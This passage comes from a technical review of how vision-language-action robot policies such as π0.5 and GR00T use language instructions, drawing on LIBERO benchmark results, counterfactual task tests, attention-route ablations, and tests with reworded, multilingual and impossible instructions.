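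The fault invalidates two sets of published scores. The models never received the new instructions for the changed tasks, so their near-zero scores there don't show that they disobeyed. In the tests of reworded instructions they received the original wording, which means the high scores aren't evidence that they can handle rewording.

The fault doesn't affect the tests that moved objects or changed their appearance, because those tests kept the original instructions. A rerun by Chen and colleagues supports this. With the objects in new positions in LIBERO Goal, π0.5 scored 34.2%, compared with 38% in the original paper. On changed tasks in the same suite, its score rose from near zero to 21.2% once it received the right instructions.

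The nonsense experiment is less clear, because Zhou and colleagues may have run it with the same code. If they did, the nonsense never reached the policy, so one would expect identical movements. Until someone repeats the experiment with the corrected code, it is weak evidence that robots ignore language.

Chen and colleagues ran the corrected tests on π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives the models' success rates in per cent, each based on 500 trials.

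| Suite | π0.5: original | π0.5: reworded | π0.5: changed task | GR00T: original | GR00T: reworded | GR00T: changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 53.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 11.0 | 95.6 | 97.6 | 9.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 21.2 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 10.0 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 17.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 10.2 |

The corrected scores on changed tasks are still low, averaging about 26% for π0.5 and 20% for GR00T. The tasks were possible. In the Object suite, a hand-written program that read the new instruction and knew the exact position of every object succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, compared with 11% for π0.5.

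The correction also makes the rewording test informative. A policy that ignored its instructions would succeed in about 10% of trials in Goal, but both models scored about 94% there with new wording, so they must have used the instructions to choose among the ten familiar tasks. They mostly failed when given instructions for anything outside those ten.

The same fault may affect other papers' results. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports scores on reworded and changed tasks under the official protocol released with LIBERO-PRO. Those scores are valid only if the code used to produce them included the fix.

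### Ignoring the words or just misusing them

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark from October 2025, tested ten models under seven kinds of change, such as different lighting or a different camera angle. For the language test, Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the instructions, for instance by adding irrelevant chatter or by describing an object through common knowledge instead of naming it. This lowered success rates by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. They suspected that the drop was relatively small because the models weren't using the instructions, and after further tests they reached a similarly strong conclusion, that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

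The rewording results don't support the claim that these policies ignore instructions "completely". With unusually worded instructions, OpenVLA lost about 50 points, π0 lost 33 and OpenVLA-OFT lost 16. A policy that ignored its instructions would have lost nothing, so these drops suggest that the original wording had been helping.

According to Fei and colleagues, when the instruction was deleted in a follow-up test, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before in the Object suite and got much worse only in Long. This is hard to reconcile with Fang's results, in which the same model's performance fell sharply in Goal and held up fairly well in Long. Fang's results are more plausible, since Goal is the suite where the scene doesn't identify the task.

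The other follow-up asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success rates dropped almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry on with the original task. LIBERO-CF later confirmed this for OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the old object in 99.6% of trials and never completed the new task when Fang and colleagues asked it for a different object. "Ignores instructions completely" therefore fairly describes OpenVLA-OFT in scenes where it had practised only one task, although it plainly depended on instructions in LIBERO Goal, where it had practised ten.

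Newer models handle rewording better. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports that its policy succeeded in 91.2% of LIBERO-Plus trials with rewritten instructions. But rewording doesn't change the correct action, so a policy can score well whether it understands the new instruction or ignores it, except in scenes like Goal's.

*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added 59 tasks to the 40 in the four LIBERO suites. Each new task started from the same arrangement of objects as an original one but required the robot to do something different. Over 20 trials of each task, π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. Success depended heavily on which part of the instruction had changed. When the instruction named a different object, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of trials, though the rate for individual tasks ranged from zero to 80%. When the instruction used position to pick out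 another object of the same kind, such as a second bowl, the rate was 11.0%. When it named a different destination, π0.5 failed in all 260 trials.

Lack of skill probably doesn't explain that last result. One new destination was the stove, and π0.5 puts a bowl on the stove in 98% of trials in LIBERO Goal, where it had practised doing so. The success rate doesn't show where the robot put things instead. But when Chen and colleagues changed the destination in LIBERO Spatial, π0.5 almost always pursued the old goal, completing the original placement in 29 of 30 trials.

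Hou and Zhao also trained π0.5 on demonstrations of the new tasks. With 56 demonstrations of a single task, its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. This shows that the movement was easy to learn, but a robot trained for one task doesn't need to use the instruction. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, it succeeded in 28% of trials on the new tasks. This fell to 4% when the training included all 40 original tasks.

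They see this as a fundamental difficulty VLAs have with varied instructions. That seems too strong, since several models exceed 95% in LIBERO Goal after learning ten tasks in one scene. Their own training was modest, adjusting only a small set of added parameters on one graphics card, and each of these scores comes from ten trials per task. The decline still fits the view that training data matters most, because neglecting heavily outnumbered tasks raises a policy's training loss only slightly.

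### Beyond LIBERO

Three teams using different tasks found broadly similar results for π0.5. Its average success rate was 13% on LIBERO-CF's new tasks, 21% on LangGap's and 26% on LIBERO-PRO's after the correction, compared with at least 93% on familiar tasks. This agreement is good evidence that the effect is real, but it doesn't show that the effect is widespread. All three teams tested models fine-tuned on LIBERO's own demonstrations, which, except in the Goal suite, do very little to make a policy rely on its instructions. Lian and colleagues add that fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model lose general abilities it gained in pretraining. These low success rates therefore apply to VLAs after this kind of narrow training, and robots with broader training may do considerably better.

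Training data are only part of the explanation. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both learned from LIBERO, yet in LIBERO-CF π0.5 touched the named object about six times as often. The models differ in pretraining and design, and OpenVLA-OFT's standard versions are each fine-tuned on a single suite, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

The tests show that instructions don't prevent goal misgeneralisation after narrow training. They don't show whether a goal image or video would have worked better, because none of them repeated the conflicting request in that form. A picture of the bowl in the drawer might have failed just as often.

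There is less evidence from physical robots, but it follows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm with four objects and a box on one table, using 100 demonstrations for each object. When asked for an object in its usual place, the robot put the right one in the box in all 40 trials, whereas a policy without instructions could only have guessed which of the four to pick. In Xing and colleagues' camera-angle experiment, the real arm failed in most trials when the instruction conflicted with the view.

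## Whether the robot acts on what an instruction means

A robot can respond to an instruction without following it. Suppose someone in the example kitchen asks for the bowl in the top drawer, and the robot opens the drawer and stops, because in training the word "drawer" went with opening drawers. The new words changed its behaviour, but it still did the wrong task. The corrected LIBERO-PRO scores suggest something similar, since π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 handled new wording well but mostly failed at new tasks.

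Some evidence that language matters to VLAs measures only whether they respond to it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions attached to recorded moments from LIBERO's Long tasks and examined the effect on the part of each model that generates movements. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly when "left" became "right". They reacted much less when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, though most people would question such an instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi point out that because they always compared the result with the original demonstration, the test shows whether the words influenced the action but not whether the model interpreted them correctly. Finding that out requires observing what the robot does when it doesn't do the task it was given.

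### What robots do instead

Chen and colleagues did this with π0.5. They distinguish counterfactual changes from what they call nuisance changes, such as new wording or a new appearance for an object, which don't change the right action. When they changed how objects looked, π0.5 succeeded in 87% of trials on average and GR00T-N1.7 in 77%. When they swapped the objects' positions but kept the same instruction, the averages were 27% and 1%.

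They then set up 381 trials with specific changes to the instruction or the scene. A person watched each video and compared the robot's behaviour with the original task, the new requirement and the other tasks in the training data. In one case, the instruction was to put a plate on the cabinet, but π0.5 grasped the bowl cleanly and put it there instead. The table gives the number of trials with each outcome.

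| Suite | Trials | Repeated the original task | Did another trained task | Mixed trained tasks | Followed or nearly followed the change | No coherent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 (52%) | 59 (15%) | 5 (1%) | 101 (27%) | 16 (4%) |

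The 27% probably overstates how often π0.5 follows a change. Of those 101 trials, 72 involved a 10 cm shift of the target or a new description of where the bowl stood, two mild changes after which the familiar behaviour could still be right. In the 291 trials with other changes, π0.5 followed the change in only 10% and fell back on trained behaviour in 87%.

The 59 trials in which the robot did a different trained task are hard to explain if it ignored its instructions. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 switched to another trained task in 21 of 30 trials and stayed with the original in seven. A policy that ignored its instructions would have stayed with the original every time. When they changed only the verb, the robot still did the original task in 27 of 33 trials. The instruction seems to select a trained behaviour, as the lookup-key argument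 predicts, but often not the one requested.

These labels depend on human judgement. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first in 91% of them on whether the robot had fallen back on trained behaviour. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. The two people agreed on the exact label in 74% of trials. For the Goal trials, an automatic check found the training demonstration closest to the robot's path, and the result matched the human label in 87 of 99 cases. The broad pattern therefore looks reliable, but the exact labels are less certain.

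GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly in the same 381 trials. It fell back on trained behaviour in 73%, followed the change in 14% and collapsed in 13%. That extends the finding to a second model family, though both models were trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations.

### Tracking the wrong object

π0.5 can adjust its rehearsed movements to an object's position even when it is reaching for the wrong object. In nine trials, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same, put another object where the requested one had always stood, and shifted that object by 10 cm. The requested object was elsewhere on the table. In all nine trials, π0.5 adjusted its path smoothly and picked up the displaced wrong object. A robot replaying fixed movements would have reached for the usual spot, and one following the instruction would have gone to the requested object.

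Nine trials is a small sample, but the result fits that of a larger test, in which the researchers shifted the right object by 10 cm and the robot followed it in 25 of 30 trials. In both tests, the camera images clearly guided the arm but didn't determine which object it went for.

Policies seem better at using vision to correct a movement when the object is close to its usual place. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects in LIBERO Goal to new places and left their usual places empty. π0.5 first closed its gripper on the right object in every trial when the object had moved less than 20 cm, in 55% of trials at 20 to 30 cm, and in 24% beyond 30 cm. They suggest that the policy uses what it sees to refine a movement towards a familiar place, but has trouble redirecting the arm to a distant one. If so, a test that moves objects only slightly will make a policy seem much better at finding the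 requested object than it is.

### Swapping the robot's internal state

Videos don't show how the policy chooses a task, so Chen and colleagues examined the intermediate results that π0.5's vision-language network stores and its action expert uses to generate movements. They took 45 Goal trials in which the robot had done the wrong trained task. For each trial, they kept the scene fixed, computed the stored results for all ten training instructions, and found the set closest to the one produced by the altered instruction. In 34 of the 45 trials, the closest set belonged to the task the robot had done. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

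This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened on 50 pairs of tasks from LIBERO's Object suite in which the second task's object was also present in the first task's scene. The robot started the first task with its normal instruction, but at every decision the researchers replaced its stored results with a set computed from the opening moment of the second task. The arm ended up nearer the second task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 control trials. The robot completed the first task in every control trial and in none of the altered ones. With GR00T-N1.7, a similar swap redirected the arm in 121 of 200 trials.

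Neither model ever completed the second task. This is not very surprising, because the swapped results came from a single opening view and were never updated as the arm moved. The swap also carried over the image of the second scene along with its instruction, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the image.

Chen and colleagues ran two smaller tests of how much the instruction influences the arm. In the first, they held the images fixed and, at a single decision, swapped in the results for a different instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards that instruction's demonstrations more than towards those of other tasks. The second test used recorded frames from a real arm. Swapping only the instruction changed the predicted target in about three quarters of 48 pairs, while swapping only the images changed it in about a fifth. The instruction evidently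 has a strong influence, but it would also have one on a policy that understood its instructions, so the evidence that π0.5 misuses them has to come from the labelled trials.

### Words that trigger movements

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in which a single colour word set off a learned movement. In a simulated coffee-making task, robots had to pick one of two objects, one nearer the top of the scene and one nearer the bottom. The instruction identified the object by position or colour. In training, "red" had gone with a downward movement, but the test put the red object at the top. The robots had practised with every object and location, so a lack of skill was unlikely to explain a wrong choice.

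The table shows what percentage of the time each model grasped the correct object, for each word in the instruction. Random choice would give 50%.

| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6 scored far worse than guessing on the colour words. A policy that ignored the colour and always grasped the same object would be right for one colour and wrong for the other, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. GR00T-N1.6's scores add up to 10%. It responded to the colour words very consistently, but "red" made it reach down regardless of what was there.

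Being-H0.5 instead tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 performed near chance and often stalled. The researchers suspect that the word and the image prompted opposite movements, which cancelled out, but they didn't test this.

During fine-tuning, the researchers froze GR00T-N1.6's image and language networks and trained only the parts that turn those networks' output into actions. Fine-tuning therefore can't have damaged whatever the networks had already learned about red objects. The shortcut more likely arose because the newly trained parts learned to map the word directly to a movement.

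### Which cue wins

These results are compatible with the vision-shortcut findings, in which robots carried on with a scene's usual task despite a new instruction, because the same model can do both. In another task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, robots packed a fast-food order. Every training sequence began with a burger, followed by either fries or a drink. The three models succeeded in 53% to 58% of trials on these sequences. When asked for fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials and still tended to start with the burger.

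So GR00T-N1.6 moved according to a colour word in the coffee task but ignored the instruction in the fast-food task. A simple explanation is that the colour word predicted which way to move in the coffee training data. In the fast-food data, the first step was always the same, so the instruction couldn't help predict it.

The labelled π0.5 trials show a similar pattern. Of the 59 switches to another trained task, 44 happened in Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task. In Spatial, where every training instruction gave the plate as the destination, the robot kept going to the plate even when the instruction named a new one. The pattern doesn't always hold, though. When Chen and colleagues replaced a Long instruction with one from a different trained task, the robot repeated the original task in only three of 12 trials.

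In LIBERO's Object suite, the scene and the instruction predict the task equally well. Zhang and colleagues made the two cues conflict in five familiar Object scenes. They gave each robot the training instruction for an object other than the scene's usual target. The requested object was present, but not where the robot had learned to find it. The gripper could then close first on the requested object, at that object's old training location, or at the location for the scene's usual task. The table shows how many trials had each result.

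| Model | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's training place | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The robots went to the requested object in only two of 1,000 trials. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took a vision shortcut. The three π models mostly responded to the instruction by going to a memorised location, where a different object now stood.

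Both strategies fit the Object demonstrations perfectly, so that suite's data can't explain why the models adopted different ones. Differences in pretraining, design or the mix of fine-tuning data may explain it. The shortcuts a model can learn seem to depend on which cues are predictive in the data, and when there are several, the one it learns depends on something about the model.

This may also explain why π0.5 so often did the old task in LIBERO-CF, the test by Fang and colleagues. Many of the tasks it requested, such as putting a banana on the plate, were not in LIBERO's training data. Without a learned behaviour that matched the instruction, the model may have repeated the task it had learned for that scene.

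### Two routes from the words to the arm

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may not have found the right object, or it may have found it and gone elsewhere. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that after an instruction changed, the new target could still be recovered from the policies' internal activity, although the robots often kept going for the old one. That doesn't show whether the information affected the arm. Zhang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by blocking connections inside π0.5.

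VLAs split their input into small pieces called tokens, such as patches of the camera image and fragments of words, and π0.5 also has tokens for the actions it is about to generate. A token takes in information from other tokens by attending to them. An instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens by two routes. On the grounding route, the image tokens attend to the word tokens, and the action tokens then attend to the image tokens, which can carry the location of the named object. On the direct route, the action tokens attend to the word tokens themselves.

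π0.5 does seem to find the object. After the researchers moved an object, the tokens of its name gave the image patches showing it 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch. For π0, the figure was 0.8. To see whether this affected the arm, they exchanged the requested object with another one, kept the instruction the same, and blocked each route in turn. The table gives the results for 200 trials in each condition.

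| Route blocked in π0.5 | Gripper first closed on the requested object | Gripper first closed at its old place | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

(The first column leaves out hits that habit could explain, which is why more trials can end in success than in a counted hit.)

Blocking the grounding route eliminated the correct reaches, so π0.5 had been using visual input to make them. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the correct reaches and halved the returns to the old place. The same instruction was steering the arm towards two different places, and the direct route usually determined where it went. In the original layout, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes led to the same place there, so training on that layout did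 little to favour one over the other.

Another experiment supports the idea that the direct route carries remembered locations. When the task was to pick up a can of alphabet soup that had been moved, the gripper closed at the can's old location in 29 of 50 trials. Zhang and colleagues then gave the direct route an instruction for a different object while keeping the soup instruction on the grounding route, and the number fell to nine.

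The two routes aren't fully separate, because the word tokens that the action tokens read already contain information from the image. Even with the direct route blocked, π0.5 completed fewer than half of the trials. How well it locates things also varies by object, and for a bottle of barbecue sauce its attention showed little preference for the right one. For π0, blocking either route produced almost no correct reaches, so that model may have failed to locate the moved object. It makes much the same mistake as π0.5, but apparently for a different reason. All of these results come from one simulated arm, and the evidence that a direct route overrides the right answer comes from one model.

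### Whether this is goal misgeneralisation

Many of these trials meet both conditions for goal misgeneralisation: the robot pursued a wrong goal that fitted the training data, and it had the skill to do the right task. "Pick up whatever stands where the soup used to be" fits the training demonstrations just as well as "pick up the soup". The instruction was clear, so this isn't a specification error. Blocking the direct route raised completed tasks from 15 to 81 without changing π0.5's parameters, so in many of those trials the robot must already have had the skill. The trials in which the wrong object had been moved are especially good examples, because the arm corrected its course to reach an object nobody had asked for.

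The definition doesn't cover every failure here. When Chen and colleagues changed the verb in a Goal instruction, π0.5 never performed the new action. It may have been unable to, which would make this a failure of capability. Other failures look more like replaying a movement than competently doing the wrong task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that, in tests on a small real arm, π0.5 put a lemon in a basket, then reached for a second fruit that wasn't there and closed its gripper on air. When the researchers moved a target to an unfamiliar place, π0.5 grasped at memorised coordinates.

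It is also debatable whether "do the trained task whose instruction sounds most like this one" is a goal. It can count as one under Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition. Either way, the robot skilfully does a task that the person in the kitchen didn't request.

A policy trained without language can't pick the wrong behaviour because of a word, but it could make the same kind of error with another cue. In the fast-food task, training always began with two burgers on the table, and the demonstrator packed one burger and then the fries, so the robots learned to go for the fries when they saw a single burger. When a test began with only one burger, they skipped it and went for the fries. The instruction hadn't changed, so the wrong step must have come from what they saw. These robots were all VLAs, but the cue doesn't depend on language, so a policy with no goal input could learn it from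 the same demonstrations.

The lookup problem can also affect policies that take pictures or demonstrations as prompts. The test with the displaced wrong object would work for them too, with a goal image or video in place of the instruction. Running it on policies trained from the same recordings would show whether policies prompted with words are more prone to this error than policies prompted with pictures.

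## Failures that occur only when goals are given in words

Giving a robot instructions in words creates new ways for it to fail, such as misreading them, and these have to be weighed against the errors that instructions prevent. Some of these failures leave the robot no worse off than if it had no goal signal. In others, the instruction causes the robot to fail at something it would otherwise have done correctly. Many also have a close counterpart when goals are given by demonstration.

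The clearest example of an instruction causing errors comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that instructions reach π0.5's arm both through the image and by a direct route that seems to carry remembered places. In a further test with a moved can of soup, they withheld the instruction from the image route. With the soup instruction on the direct route, the gripper still first closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 trials. Without it, the gripper never did. When they instead withheld the accurate instruction from only the direct route, correct reaches rose from 21 to 41. A goal image might trigger remembered places in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

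### Rewording and background talk

People rarely phrase a request exactly as it appears in the training data. Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, asked paid online workers to reword the instructions for simulated tasks, and kept the versions that reviewers judged faithful. They also added irrelevant remarks before or after the original instructions, some about things like the weather and others about where an object was. The table gives π0's success rates in per cent.

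| LIBERO suite | Original | Reworded by people | Short unrelated remark | Long unrelated remark | Remark about an object's location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 91.5 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 55.6 |
| Object | 97.5 | 89.7 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| Spatial | 96.7 | 88.0 | 94.9 | 76.9 | 80.9 |
| Long | 88.5 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 73.0 |

Rewording the instruction lowered π0's success rate by 8 to 13 percentage points. The older OpenVLA's fell by 27 points on the Spatial tasks. Remarks added to the instruction lowered success most on the Goal tasks, which the robot can identify only from the instruction. A long remark there halved π0's success rate.

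In at least some of these failures, the robot pursued the wrong goal. When a long remark came before the command to turn on the stove, π0 picked up a cup, which it didn't do when it received the command alone. In Habitat, a simulated home, a robot had to find a lid and take it to a black table. When the request also mentioned an apple on the sofa, the robot went to the sofa to look for the lid. The published scores count only successes, so they don't show how common such errors were.

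These losses seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, where rewording lowered π0.5's score by less than two points in every LIBERO suite and their real arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with reworded requests. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, explain much of the disagreement. To measure how much each policy depended on its instruction, they gave it the instruction for another task in the same scene and recorded how much its success rate fell. They then reworded the correct instruction.

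Across three policies and four suites, rewording lowered success rates only where a policy depended heavily on the instruction. The original OpenVLA did so in all four suites, and rewording cut its success rate in the Spatial suite from 85.6% to 47.6%. Success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell only in the Goal suite, and by much less. Some scores therefore stayed stable only because the policy hardly used the wording, but that can't explain π0.5's high scores on reworded Goal tasks or on the real arm. π0.5 seems to handle rewording better than older models.

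It also matters which words change. Li, Tan and colleagues reworded instructions without changing the names of objects, which lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score in Goal by 10.4 points. They note that another test set, LIBERO-Para, which also changes how objects are named, lowered the same model's score there by about 33 points. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates on LIBERO-Para from 51% to 82% across the open models it compared, so the problem remains. A likely cause is the repetitive wording of robot datasets, which *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* documents. A policy that has seen only the word "stove" in its robot training may not connect "cooker" with the same movements.

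A researcher in Li and Tan's group judged that 78 of their 240 rewordings changed the task, although a language model had approved them. A failure on one of those 78 could be a specification error. Excluding them kept the measured losses within the original margins of error, so these rewordings don't explain the effect.

The problems caused by reworded instructions and irrelevant talk are not unique to language. The closest equivalent of a reworded instruction is a second demonstration of the same task with a different person or layout. Li, Han and colleagues found that a robot given video prompts performs poorly when the target has moved if it was trained only on closely matched scenes. The equivalent of irrelevant talk is irrelevant objects in a goal image, and Sundaresan and colleagues found that such objects often led a goal-image policy to pick up the wrong thing. However, people can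 leave irrelevant remarks out of an instruction more easily than they can remove irrelevant objects from a scene before photographing it.

### Instructions in other languages

Translation is a more extreme kind of rewording. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages and gave them to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The table shows the range of success rates across the nine languages, in per cent.

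| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-OFT: English | OpenVLA-OFT: other languages | π0.5: English | π0.5: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2–64.0 | 97.8 | 67.8–75.4 |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2–97.8 | 98.8 | 67.8–80.8 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4–15.2 | 97.6 | 11.4–16.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 65.0–84.4 | 93.4 | 70.8–77.6 |

In Goal, both models did little better in any foreign language than a robot that always does the same one of the ten tasks.

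Dong and colleagues also asked when during a task the instruction matters. At each step $t$, they calculated how strongly a small change in the model's representation of the words would alter the predicted action, and did the same for the image. Averaging over the pieces of each input gives $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ and $g_t^{\text{vis}}$, and their ratio measures how much the step relies on language:

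$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. At steps where the ratio was high, the model's internal state under a foreign-language instruction tended to differ most from its state under the English one.

To check that these steps matter, the researchers corrected π0.5's internal state by shifting it towards examples recorded with English instructions. With Chinese instructions, π0.5 averaged 56.7% without correction, 65.8% when they corrected randomly chosen steps, and 80.3% when they corrected the same number of language-sensitive steps. Correcting every step gave 79.6%, so the instruction seems to have most of its effect at a limited number of steps.

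They then examined 100 failures and recorded when each first went irrecoverably wrong. In 53 cases the arm was moving to its target, and in 18 it was grasping. They attribute this mainly to the robot not identifying what the instruction refers to. That is plausible, but the labels don't show whether the arm went to a different object or just missed the right one.

*Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate language from the other possible causes. It tested several VLAs with instructions in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic, and with no instruction. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT lost 28 to 30 points in the foreign languages and 27.5 points with no instruction. π0.5 lost 38 to 42 points in the foreign languages and 43.5 with no instruction. Both models were built on networks trained mainly on English, and both performed about as well with a foreign-language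 instruction as with none.

Models built on Qwen, a family of multilingual vision-language models, behaved differently. In Goal, one of them lost 2 points when instructed in Chinese, 87 in French and 92.5 with no instruction. Its robot training had been mainly in English, so its ability to follow Chinese must have come largely from pretraining. That supports the argument that language lets a robot use knowledge it didn't get from demonstrations, although the benefit was small in French.

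Findings conflict on whether an instruction in a foreign language can be worse than none. With foreign-language instructions, OpenVLA-OFT had a success rate of 49% to 64% in Spatial, well below the 83.2% that Fang and colleagues measured with the instruction deleted. But Chen, Li and colleagues found that its success rate in Spatial fell about as much with foreign-language instructions as with none. The translations or test settings may account for the difference.

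Demonstrating a goal doesn't require a shared language, but if the demonstrator is a person, the robot has to map the movements of a human hand onto its own gripper. This is the closest counterpart to interpreting a sentence in a foreign language. In Jain and colleagues' tests, BC-Z succeeded much less often when shown videos of people instead of robots, while Vid2Robot was hardly affected.

### Impossible requests

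An instruction can ask for something the scene doesn't allow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how robots respond to such instructions in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, using ICBench, a benchmark they built from 30 LIBERO tasks. They changed a few words in each instruction so that it contradicted the scene. "Pick up the black bowl" became "pick up the white bowl" where there was no white bowl, and another instruction asked for an object to go under something instead of on it. They counted how often the robot completed the original task, with 50 trials of each version.

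π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT completed it in 76% to 99.8% of trials, depending on the suite and the kind of contradiction. The researchers call this "linguistic blindness". They also tested π0 on a real arm whose task was to put a blue cube in an open drawer. It frequently did so even when the instruction named an attribute that no object had or an impossible position. They give no number of trials, so this is only an illustration.

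"Blindness" is too strong a name for this result. The models usually completed the original task even in Goal, where the scene doesn't identify it, so they must have used the rest of the sentence but not the word that made the request impossible. Picking up the black bowl also isn't obviously wrong, since a helpful person asked for a white bowl might well offer a black one if it were the only bowl there. Putting a bottle on a cabinet when asked to put it underneath is harder to defend.

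Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*. They tested six trained models from 200 starting arrangements in LIBERO Goal and recorded whether the arm moved and which of the ten tasks, if any, it completed. When the instruction was blank, all six models still started moving in every trial, and five completed a task in 30.5% to 94% of trials. When told to do something impossible, two versions of GR00T N1.7 still completed a task in 61% to 73% of trials.

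Their explanation is that the training data contains no examples of a robot declining to act. Every demonstration begins with a task and ends when it is done, and some teams also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

The three safeguards they tried had mixed results:

- Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six models.
- A check that held the arm still if the instruction barely changed the planned movement worked for five of the six, but only on inputs that didn't describe a task.
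- Further training on examples of holding still prevented the robot from completing tasks when the input was blank or meaningless. It didn't reliably keep the arm in place or stop it from starting on impossible requests.

Other researchers have trained robots to refuse. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to recognise instructions a robot should reject, such as unsafe or physically impossible ones, and a dataset of over 14,000 samples that includes such instructions. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) distinguishes eight situations in which a robot should hold back, including one where the requested result already exists. But *VLN-NF* (2026), which covers robots that navigate to a named object, warns that an agent that can report "not found" may give up too early.

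The equivalent for a shown goal would be a picture of a bowl that isn't in the kitchen. This mismatch is less likely when the person takes the picture in the same room, because a camera can only record what is there. It could easily happen with a video from another house or a picture from an image generator. In an example Skild AI selected, its robot used a cup in place of the watering can shown in its video. The company presents the substitution as intelligent, but a similar one would count as a failure on ICBench. Vid2Robot and BC-Z both sometimes completed a task when given a blank video, the counterpart to a blank instruction.

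### Instructions about manner

People also use language to say how to do a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end" when the task is "put the carrot on the plate". Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether five VLAs could use this kind of guidance. They had a vision-language model watch simulated trials that had failed and write a correction for each one. Then they reran the trials from the same starting points. Some reruns added the correction to the instruction, some added a version with its advice reversed, and some kept the original instruction but changed the random numbers behind the robot's movements. The table shows the percentage of failed trials that succeeded when rerun.

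| Models | Failed trials | New random numbers only | Correction | Reversed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two VLAs built to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The first comparison gave the plain retries an advantage unrelated to language, because they got new random numbers while the corrected trials kept the ones that had just led to failure. It is therefore weaker evidence against the corrections than it seems. Comparing the corrections with their opposites is fairer, and no model did clearly better with the corrections.

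In another test, a second model monitored the robot and added an instruction for the next step at every check. This lowered success by 13 points for the general VLAs and 17 for the others. Some of these instructions may have been wrong, but extra words seem to disturb these policies even when they are relevant, as irrelevant remarks about the weather also do.

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data, in which one sentence usually describes a whole demonstration. Such data teaches a policy which task a sentence goes with, but not how words such as "left" or "higher" should change a movement. So they added 272,662 descriptions of individual segments of existing recordings and trained the models further. In about 84% of the trials they compared, the arm then moved further in the direction the correction specified than it did when given the reversed correction. After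 the same amount of further training on the original instructions, it did so in about 53%, where chance is 50%.

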